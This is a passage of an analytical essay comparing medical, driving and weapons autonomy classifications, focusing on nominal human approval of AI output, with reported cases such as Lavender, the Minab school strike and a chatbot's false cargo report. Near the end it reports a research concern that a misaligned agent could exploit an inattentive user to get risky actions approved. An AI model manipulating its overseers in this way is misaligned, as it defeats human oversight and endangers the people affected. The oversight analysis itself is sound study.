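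The level depends on who provides the fallback. If the car relies even occasionally on a remote person to take over the driving to reach safety, SAE classifies it as Level 3. If it can always stop safely by itself and then get advice, it can be Level 4. This distinction matters for safety because a lost connection is much more dangerous for a car that needs someone to steer it. But a Level 4 taxi that needs advice every few minutes may depend on human judgment more than a Level 3 car that rarely needs help.

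German law partly fills this gap by requiring a technical supervisor to evaluate the manoeuvres that a stopped car proposes. This makes the supervisor an approver, much like the insurer's clerk. To find out who decided, an investigator would need the camera images, the exchange between the car and the supervisor, and the number of other vehicles the supervisor was handling.

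## Weapons: definitions based on who selects the target

The US military classifies weapons by who selects the target, which seems closer to asking who decided than a manufacturer's statement or a division of driving tasks. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, contains the definitions and replaced a version from 2012. It applies only to that department, and Human Rights Watch pointed out in its review of the directive that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

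### Three kinds of weapon system

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

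| Weapon system | Who selects the target | Position of the operator | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | In the loop | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | On the loop | Required, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Out of the loop | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and choose when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over selecting targets. A homing missile that finds its target only after launch also qualifies if its crew uses it in a way that makes other targets unlikely to come within its view.

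The directive distinguishes a specific group of targets from a type of target. If an officer sees six tanks on a road and sends a weapon to destroy those six, the officer has selected the targets, because the six tanks are a specific group. If the officer instead orders the weapon to destroy any tank of that model in the valley, the weapon is autonomous, because the directive doesn't count a model of tank as a specific group. The officer has still made an important decision in the second case, but the weapon applies it to particular tanks the officer may never have seen.

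### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not explain what level is appropriate or who decides.

American officials have defended the flexible wording by arguing that no single level suits every weapon. A ship's gun may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while staff may spend days planning an attack on a building. This is a fair point, but the wording could still set a minimum for each kind of use. Without a minimum, it is hard to show that anybody has broken the rule.

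The judgment also has to be about the use of force, but not necessarily about each target. A commander might exercise it by choosing when and where to switch on an autonomous weapon. Because the duty is to *allow* judgment, a weapon can comply even if its operator never exercises any. Medical software can similarly pass the FDA's test by enabling a review that no doctor carries out.

The department prefers "judgment" to "control". According to Human Rights Watch, the 2023 version removed several references to control, and an official explained that the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgment. International talks more commonly use "meaningful human control", a standard that would be harder to meet if the operator had the opportunity to think but didn't take it.

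The directive also sets more concrete requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The operator's screen must clearly show which actions the person performs and which the system performs. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment. People who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

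### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before use.

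At the first review, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. At the second review, reviewers check that tests, training and the operator's controls have shown that all this works in realistic conditions. Lawyers review the weapon both times. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or intended targets requires a new review.

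Even autonomous weapons don't always need the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. It isn't required for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. When campaigners asked again in 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

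Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review because an operator selects their targets. The exemption has a practical basis, since the category includes ordinary guided missiles and three of the department's most senior officials would struggle to review each of them twice. But it depends on the operator's selection being a real decision.

### How an acceptance changes the category

Suppose a headquarters uses software that searches satellite pictures and intercepted messages and proposes buildings to attack.

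1. The software nominates a building. It has no weapon attached, and the directive doesn't apply to systems "that are not weapon systems".
2. An operator looks at the nomination for ten seconds and accepts it. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, so the operator has now selected the building.
3. Another officer enters the coordinates into a missile, which can fly only to that building. The missile is at most semi-autonomous, so it doesn't need a senior review.

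If the headquarters removed the operator and connected the software directly to the missile, the combination would be an autonomous weapon, and senior officials would have to review it twice. But if the operator accepts every nomination, the same buildings are hit with or without the operator. Similarly, the clerk's signature changes how the insurer's refusal is classified but not the outcome. Sparrow's fighter pilot, who fires at an icon because software has marked it as hostile, would also count as having selected the target.

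The gap would remain even if the software were built into the weapon, because the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to point out potential targets to operators. Software that nominates targets is therefore not subject to the senior review, either because it isn't part of a weapon or because it is part of a semi-autonomous one.

On a stricter reading, an operator who accepts every nomination arguably fails the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which requires that "operator control is retained" over selection. Commanders must also use weapons in a way that is consistent with the weapons' approval, and may not use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without the review, so a commander who knows that operators accept every nomination might be breaking this rule. But the directive doesn't require anyone to find out whether the acceptance is nominal. It sets no minimum time,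 and it doesn't require an independent look at the evidence or a measure of how often operators catch errors. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update.

The law of war still applies to any attack based on the software's output, and the department's general principles for AI require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Such software can also prevent mistakes, for instance by detecting a playground that a tired analyst has missed.

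### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. For suspected junior militants, the main check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups' fighters were men.

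At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. More importantly, the check could catch only one kind of error, which was Lavender marking a woman. The officer would still approve an attack on a male civilian whom Lavender had marked because his name or pattern of phone use resembled a fighter's, so the approval was nominal for most mistakes.

According to the sources, the army began relying on the list after its staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender about 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of its 37,000 names were wrong. The sources also said the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a militant.

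If this account is right, the software misidentified individuals, but the decisive error was allowing bombings based on its output without an independent check of the evidence. The senior officers who allowed this were in the best position to prevent it because they could have known the error rate and required a better check. An approving officer could have looked at the underlying intelligence in a particular case, but 20 seconds would hardly have been enough time.

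The Israeli army disputes the account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, because the army described what analysts are supposed to do and the officers described what they did. Directive 3000.09 doesn't bind Israel, but under its definitions Lavender wouldn't be a weapon, and an operator would count as having selected each name.

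### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed an estimated 150 to about 180 people, most of them children. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a Pentagon finding that an American "targeting error" was responsible.

How the error happened is much less certain, because most of what is known comes from officials speaking to journalists. In July, members of Congress were still demanding the Pentagon's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full document had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the matter was still under investigation.

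Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a post in an openly partisan newsletter, takes much of its material from the Bloomberg article. The headline overstates the post's findings, which also include old intelligence and staff cuts. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances apparently divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite picture showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst reportedly noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, also attributes the strike to an analyst's missed note and systems that didn't share information.

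Seven years later, the main database still listed a military site. Sources told CNN that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, Military Times, 2026).

The pace made it less likely that anyone would notice. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, although many people worked in parallel. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, helped staff build and vet lists of targets in minutes instead of hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

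The decisive error was probably that the 2019 correction never reached the database people used to choose targets. Whoever managed those systems could have prevented this years before the war. Targeting staff could also have caught the error in February by looking at a recent picture. More time to study the database entry wouldn't have helped them, because the entry was wrong. They needed other evidence and time to look at it.

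Maven's role is harder to judge. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, these staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir didn't think it was supposed to perform. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call this division of knowledge a failure of tracing. Palantir later added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies, which suggests that the check was technically possible but doesn't prove that the company had a duty to provide it earlier.

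In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who blamed humans. Maven could still have played a part. People created the false entry and failed to correct it, and people also chose to rely on software at a speed that left little time for checking.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets but that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Lawmakers asked whether a human had *verified* the target. Human approval, even if it happened, doesn't answer that, because a person can approve a target without looking at anything that might show it is a school.

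Directive 3000.09 would have helped little here even if everyone had followed it. It is meant to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", mainly attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If the missiles flew to the coordinates they were given, they worked as designed. Commanders intended to hit that place but were wrong about what it was.

### The Chinese ship

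In spring 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation when officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

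Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), also based on CNN's reporting, adds that the analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false". CNN didn't say what the ship was actually carrying. Central Command did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

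The chatbot made the first mistake, but the more important one was circulating its answer as intelligence without adequate checking. The analyst had the manifest and was best placed to compare it with the chatbot's answer. Anyone who reviewed the analyst's work before it went out could also have asked for the evidence. Officials later caught the error, though it isn't clear how.

This case differs from a nominal approval because a commander who ordered the boarding might have thought about it for hours, weighed the risk of war with China and made a real decision on a false premise. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the premise. The directive's categories wouldn't have drawn attention to the problem, because a chatbot that reads manifests isn't a weapon.

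### When a commander answers for subordinates

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes they neither committed nor ordered. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets out the conditions in Article 28. Roughly, they are:

- The people who committed the crimes were under the commander's effective command or control.
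- The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit them.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or refer them for investigation.
- The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

The United States and Israel haven't joined the court, but customary international law contains a similar doctrine. The "should have known" standard seems to fit a commander who sets the pace of approvals. A commander who allows 20 seconds per target and has been told that one name in ten is wrong can work out that innocent people will die.

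However, command responsibility normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack on them. An operator who believes that a school is a barracks doesn't intend to attack civilians, so there may be no crime for which the commander could be responsible. As operators trust the software more, the doctrine becomes harder to use against the person who made them depend on it.

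Prosecutors might argue that the operator was reckless. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not. An operator who knows that many nominations are wrong and approves them without reading them might meet that standard, which would also make it possible to hold the commander responsible. Recklessness would be much harder to show if everyone had told the operator that the list was reliable.

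According to Erfan, the UN thinks the Minab strike probably meets the legal definition of a war crime. If a court agreed, prosecutors would still have to show which commander had control over the people responsible and what that commander should have known. Civilian officials may make some of the relevant choices, such as cutting the staff who review civilian harm. The Rome Statute is more lenient towards civilian superiors. Unless they were effectively acting as military commanders, they can be held responsible only if they knew about the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them.

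A more direct approach is to ask whether the commander broke a duty of their own. The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A commander who sets a pace that makes verification impossible could violate this duty even if each operator acted in good faith. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a commander under attack has more excuse for speed than one who chose the date of an offensive. But a failure to take precautions isn't automatically a war crime, and the state may be responsible for it without any individual facing trial.

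Military discipline has a lower threshold. Under American military law, a service member can be guilty of dereliction of duty through neglect, though commanders often use administrative penalties instead. In 2015, an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members, including a general, but didn't bring criminal charges. It said the attack wasn't a war crime because the personnel hadn't known they were striking a hospital. A commander who set too fast a pace could face the same sort of penalty, but only if investigators examined more than the final approval.

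### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, finished in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also write the directive's senior review into law. Both houses of Congress still had to agree on a bill before any of these rules could become law.

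"Ultimate human responsibility" could make things worse if it meant only that there must always be a person to blame. An operator who accepts every target the system nominates would meet that requirement. The more useful provisions would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, give operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

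Such records would have helped at Minab if they showed the age of the intelligence and whether anyone had compared it with a recent picture. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which might include incidents like the one with the Chinese ship. The draft would ban using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using AI to choose nuclear targets.

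The committee also wanted the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The office that would test the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. More systems and fewer testers would make it harder to find out whether the people who approve the systems' output can catch mistakes.

### The talks in Geneva

Negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

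Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording became weaker overnight. A "protocol", which would be a binding addition to the convention, became an "instrument" of uncertain legal status. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the outcome he describes matches the news agency's account.

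The United States has long opposed a new treaty. In 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support, according to Human Rights Watch. Løvold blames the United States and Russia for weakening the text. Both countries want more freedom to develop these weapons. Some argue that existing law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but that law doesn't specify what a person must do before accepting a target nominated by a machine.

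The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog, repeated the call for this ban less than two weeks after the Geneva meeting ended.

A treaty limited to weapons that select their own targets might not cover Lavender or Maven, because a person formally accepts their output. Requiring meaningful human control over all attacks could cover them, if the drafters defined "meaningful" by what the person had time to check and what evidence they saw. Campaigners seem aware of the problem. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots warned about "AI in the targeting cycle", which includes software that never fires a weapon.

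## The three schemes compared

The three official schemes all describe how people and machines divide work, but they classify different things, so the same quick confirmation by a person can be decisive under one scheme and irrelevant under another.

| | Medical software | Cars | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scheme classifies | The stated use of the output and the patient's condition | How a feature divides the driving task | Who selects the target |
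| Who classifies, and when | The manufacturer, usually before sale and again if the stated use changes | The manufacturer, from what it intends the feature to do | The military, before development and use |
| Assumption about the person | Can detect wrong recommendations, unless the condition is critical | Watches the road up to Level 2; responds to requests at Level 3 | Selects the target, if the weapon is semi-autonomous |
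| Effect of a higher class | None by itself | None by itself | Review by senior officials, with exceptions |
| Responsibility | Not assigned | Driving tasks, but not legal responsibility | Duties of care, but not blame for a particular mistake |

The effects differ partly because of who wrote the rules. IMDRF and SAE can't impose legal duties on anyone, whereas the Department of Defense wrote rules for its own weapons and staff, so it could require a review directly.

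### A ten-second confirmation

Suppose a program sorts images into two categories, and a person has ten seconds to confirm each result. With suitable training data, much the same program could look for skin cancer in photographs, obstacles in images from a car, or tanks in drone video.

In a skin clinic, the category depends on the use the manufacturer states. In a similar pair of examples from IMDRF, software that identifies whether a skin lesion is malignant or benign is in Category IV, while software that supplements the other information a clinician uses to make this diagnosis is in Category III. The disease is equally dangerous in both, so only the stated use differs. Yet under either statement, the clinician might look at the photograph and the verdict for ten seconds and click "confirm". An experienced dermatologist can recognise many harmless moles that quickly, so this may be a real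 decision, but ten seconds leaves hardly any time for the other information that the second statement mentions.

In a car, a program that only pointed out obstacles would leave all the driving to the driver, which is Level 0. If the car steered and braked using the program's verdicts while the driver supervised, the nearest level would be 2. The match is poor because a Level 2 driver doesn't confirm verdicts. A car at 70 mph travels 313 metres in ten seconds, so there is no time to wait for an answer. A person can confirm a verdict only if the car has stopped, as when a remote assistant tells a driverless taxi, which is at Level 4, that the object ahead is an empty bag.

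The drone is semi-autonomous if it fires only at vehicles an operator has confirmed as tanks, because the operator selects each target.

Now suppose the designers remove the person.

| Use of the program | With the person | Without the person |
|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs, "diagnoses" | Category IV | Category IV |
| Skin photographs, "supplements other information" | Category III | Category IV, under a new statement |
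| Moving car with a supervising driver | Level 2 | Level 3 or 4, after a redesign |
| Stopped taxi with a remote assistant | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Armed drone | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |

The first row stays the same because the category never depended on the clinician's confirmation. IMDRF's later document would describe the software as autonomous instead of non-autonomous, but that is only a description. In the second row, the manufacturer must rewrite its statement because the software no longer assists a clinician.

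The moving car needs new engineering as well as new wording. It reaches Level 3 if it still needs someone to take over and Level 4 if it doesn't. The taxi stays at Level 4 because the assistant was never its fallback. The drone changes type even if its program stays the same, because the program now selects the targets.

The schemes give different results when users remove the person from the decision without telling the manufacturer. A clinic that sends out the program's verdicts without reading them is still using Category III software, and a Level 2 driver who falls asleep is still in a Level 2 car. The weapons directive is stricter, because it forbids commanders to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without the required review. It can do this because the military both classifies the weapon and uses it, whereas a medical manufacturer has much less control over what happens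 in a clinic.

### Where responsibility moves

Each scheme moves a task from one party to another. This does not transfer blame by itself, but a court or regulator may then assign responsibility based on who now has the task.

In medicine, the decision passes from the human to the system when the manufacturer claims that the software diagnoses rather than assists. The manufacturer has then taken on the task of getting the diagnosis right, even if a clinician still confirms every one. In cars, the system takes over watching the road at Level 3, and at Level 4 it also becomes the fallback when something goes wrong. In weapons, the decision passes to the system when the operator stops selecting targets. More responsibility then falls on the commander who activates the weapon and the senior officials who approved it, rather than on its manufacturer.

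A ten-second confirmation therefore leaves target selection with the drone's operator. In the clinic, the same confirmation doesn't affect the category if the manufacturer claims a diagnosis, and in a moving car it comes too late to be useful.

This makes it risky to apply one field's rule in another. If a medical regulator adopted the weapons rule, any diagnosis that a clinician confirmed would count as the clinician's own, however little time the clinic allowed for confirming it. But military reviewers might benefit from borrowing from the driving levels, which specify who is supposed to notice a danger and respond. A reviewer who asked who had that job with the drone might conclude that an operator with ten seconds can't do it.

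### What the classifications leave out

All three schemes classify a design or a declared use in advance, regardless of how the person then behaves. Suppose the program is wrong about 50 of every 1,000 images. One reviewer catches 40 of these errors and misses 10, while another confirms every result and misses all 50. The second reviewer exposes patients or targets to five times as many mistakes, but the medical category or weapon type is the same in both cases.

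American officials have acknowledged the problem for weapons. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to international talks as saying that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes would exercise "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". Under the directive's definition of target selection, that operator would still have selected the targets.

Regulators have to classify a product before people use it, so they can't base the first classification on how its users behave, but they could revise it later. IMDRF already recommends that manufacturers keep monitoring their software after sale, and that incident investigators consider using logs like a flight recorder. The skin clinic's software could easily record how long each confirmation took. But IMDRF calls for a new category only when a change to the software alters the manufacturer's statement,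 so a log full of ten-second confirmations wouldn't change the category. Similarly, a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms change substantially, but not if its operators stop looking at the video.

Ghanem criticises standards for checking software on similar grounds. Under one of them, IEEE 1012, a checker counts as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two organisations can meet this standard and still use the same AI model, and so miss the same errors. Ghanem would compare miss rates instead of inferring independence from an organisation chart. The same reasoning applies to a person whose job title is "reviewer".

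### Limits of the comparison

Diagnoses are separate events, so a clinic can time each confirmation and find out later whether it was right. Driving is continuous, so someone supervising a Level 2 car for three hours never approves anything, and after a crash an investigator has to find out whether they were paying attention at one particular moment. A clinic can also plant errors in the queue to test its staff, but testing drivers that way on a public road would be reckless.

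Patients also have choices that targets don't. A patient can agree to a diagnosis by software, ask for a second opinion or refuse a biopsy. If patients know and accept that nobody else will look at the photograph, a nominal approval adds nothing, and leaving it out would be more honest. Their agreement means little if the clinic has told them that a doctor reviews every result. The people in the tank have agreed to nothing and can't appeal. Road users are in between, since a driver chooses to turn on the automation but a pedestrian has no say.

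The systems also have different purposes. If the skin program never made a mistake, the main remaining reason for a human decision would be something like Susienka's idea of respect for the patient. A weapon that never made a mistake would still kill people, and anyone who thinks a person must answer for each death would still object to it. Enemies also use decoys and camouflage to fool classifiers, so test results may be a worse guide to performance in use for a weapon than for the skin program, which makes an independent human check more valuable.

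### Naming the user's role

The five levels in Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents describe the user instead of the machine, so the scale might seem to avoid the problem. The levels run from an operator at level 1 to an observer at level 5, whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

Suppose the skin program becomes an agent that books biopsies for lesions it classifies as malignant, and a clinician has ten seconds to confirm each booking. This resembles level 1, because the agent can't carry out a suggestion until the user approves it. But a level 1 user is supposed to plan and direct the work throughout, and this clinician only reacts to what the agent has done, so she is more like a level 4 approver, who signs off on consequential actions. If she confirms everything, she has about as much influence as an observer.

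Feng and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and list how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question for level 4. They also ask how to stop a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, from exploiting an inattentive user to get risky actions approved. They point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money may be about as risky as one that needs none.

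One of the three schemes includes a proposal for an independent body to test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. In the test, an agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't do well enough, a user starts giving approvals, then advice, and then more active help until it does. The agent's level depends on the least involvement it needed from the user.

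This measures how much help an agent needs, but not how much attention a busy user will give it. If the biopsy agent is accurate enough to pass once someone approves its bookings, a tester who approves them all unread will get the same result as one who studies every photograph. The certificate would lapse if the agent's tools or operating environment changed. That rule could be useful if "environment" included the clinician's workload, but Feng and colleagues describe changes to things like the software the agent works in.

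Under the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, the assessor picks one of these levels. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. Another part of the assessment gives an agent the lowest autonomy score if a human must be in the loop for every action, so a nominal approval could make the biopsy agent look safer. It wouldn't lower the final rating, though, because a high score on any one item makes an agent high risk, and an agent scores high if it handles regulated data, which would normally include health records.

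Users may not pay attention even at a low level. *Defining AI Agents* warns of over-reliance on agents at level 1. Scales based on the machine have a similar gap. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) extends the idea of vehicle levels to other agents. At level 3 of its scale, the agent decides when to hand control back to a person, but the level doesn't show whether the person is ready to take it.

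Naming the role therefore mostly restates the problem, but more usefully. It is easier to check whether a clinician really acted as an approver than whether a machine was really at level 4, because we can look at her time logs and the errors she caught.

### The case against levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report to the Pentagon by a Defense Science Board task force, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy. The task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels and concluded that the studies didn't help designers much and could even do harm.

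One objection was that a machine can be at several levels at once, because it performs several functions and people may control only some of them. Firlej and Taeihagh give two examples. A precision-guided munition may move and detonate by itself, but it doesn't choose its target. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, can find targets with motion detectors but can't move or fire by itself. The division of control between people and the machine can also change during a mission.

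The task force also objected that levels draw attention to the computer instead of to how well it works with people. If engineers treat the levels as steps to climb, they build the functions needed for the next level, and the military then needs extra staff to fill the gaps between those functions. The task force wrote that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol of "unmanned" aircraft.

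The task force blamed this partly on a misreading of Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale. It said Sheridan meant the scale to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time, not to set milestones for developing better machines.

Designers would explicitly divide mental tasks between the computer and people, rather than choose a level. They would do this for each stage of a mission and each rank from vehicle operator to commander. The task force warned that designers often make these choices without examining them, which leads to failures that people later blame on "human error".

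For the skin program, the tasks might include checking that the photograph is clear, comparing it with older ones, considering the patient's history and deciding whether to do a biopsy. If the clinic wrote these next to the clinician's name, it would probably notice that ten seconds isn't enough for all four. The list would improve on "a clinician confirms the result", but it would still be a plan, and the clinic could give her all four tasks and keep the ten-second limit.

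The task force thought the military was using too little autonomy, partly because some leaders feared that computers would act without control. It thought talk of levels made these fears worse. Four months later, the department issued the first version of its weapons directive, which has no numbered levels. The directive classifies weapons only by target selection, so it largely avoids the problem of a weapon being at several levels at once.

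### The case for keeping them

Levels are still a convenient way to tell people in advance what others expect of them. A car buyer needs to know whether they may stop watching the road, and a level makes this clearer than a list of mental tasks for each stage of a journey would. The *TrustX* framework cites SAE's levels as evidence that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. Levels can also help regulators decide what to test. Feng and colleagues suggest looking more closely at long-term planning in agents at levels 4 and 5, and at how agents at levels 2 and 3 ask for feedback.

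Most of the task force's objections concern using levels as a plan for building machines. They are weaker against using levels as labels, especially if each label covers one feature, as SAE's do. Without a common scale, manufacturers would describe the user's role in their own words, and buyers would find it harder to compare products or notice that a duty had shifted to them.

A regulator could keep the levels and attach conditions to them. For example, it could accept the Category III statement for the skin program only if clinicians have time to consult the other information the statement mentions. It could also require the manufacturer to test how many planted errors clinicians catch in that time. A clinic that allowed ten seconds would be using the program outside its category. These conditions would make classification slower and more expensive, and a small clinic might struggle to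 keep the necessary records. The expense would be easier to justify for cancer software than for software that stores blood pressure readings, for which a simple label is probably enough.

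## Who should answer when the approver did not decide

Stricter conditions on a category might prevent some nominal approvals, but they don't help a patient already harmed by one. The insurer's patient could turn to the clerk who signed the refusal, the insurer that set the quota, the manufacturer that built the software, or several of them. The party best able to explain the refusal may not be the one that should compensate the patient.

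### The approver

By signing, the clerk in effect promises everyone who relies on the form that a person has checked the claim. If careless signers faced no consequences, nobody would have much reason to trust a signature. People also usually try harder to avoid mistakes they may have to answer for.

Liability can make the clerk more careful only if the clerk is able to take more care. A clerk who read every forty-page file would finish nine of the day's 300 and soon lose the job. A frightened clerk might instead overrule every refusal without reading the files, because patients don't sue over claims that an insurer pays. The insurer also demanded the promise knowing that nobody could keep it in 96 seconds, and the insurer led patients to rely on it.

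In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names what can happen to such a clerk. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". The operators had made it worse, but they had acted on wrong information from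 a badly designed control room, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At very steep angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct way to recover from a stall, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

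Elish traces this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. The insurer's software likewise works as designed if it waits for a signature, so any wrongful refusal looks like the clerk's mistake.

The pilots had less excuse than the plant's operators. As Elish accepts, the pilots had enough information to recover, but the operators did not. The clerk falls between them, with the file on the screen but no time to read it. Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to six known accidents involving massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the error, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries.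 Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly when people want an immediate explanation for a dramatic accident.

She chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often it happens. She also writes about public blame rather than legal liability. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence, so the clerk is probably more likely to lose their job than to pay damages.

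A defender of holding approvers liable could reply that liability gives them a reason to say no to their employers. A doctor who could lose her licence for signing refusals she hasn't read can tell the insurer that she won't sign 300 a day. If the law requires a doctor's signature, the insurer can't easily replace her with someone who has less to lose. This argument is good when applied to professions whose members are scarce and well organised. Liability doesn't help our clerk much, because the insurer could hire another one within days.

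### The deployer

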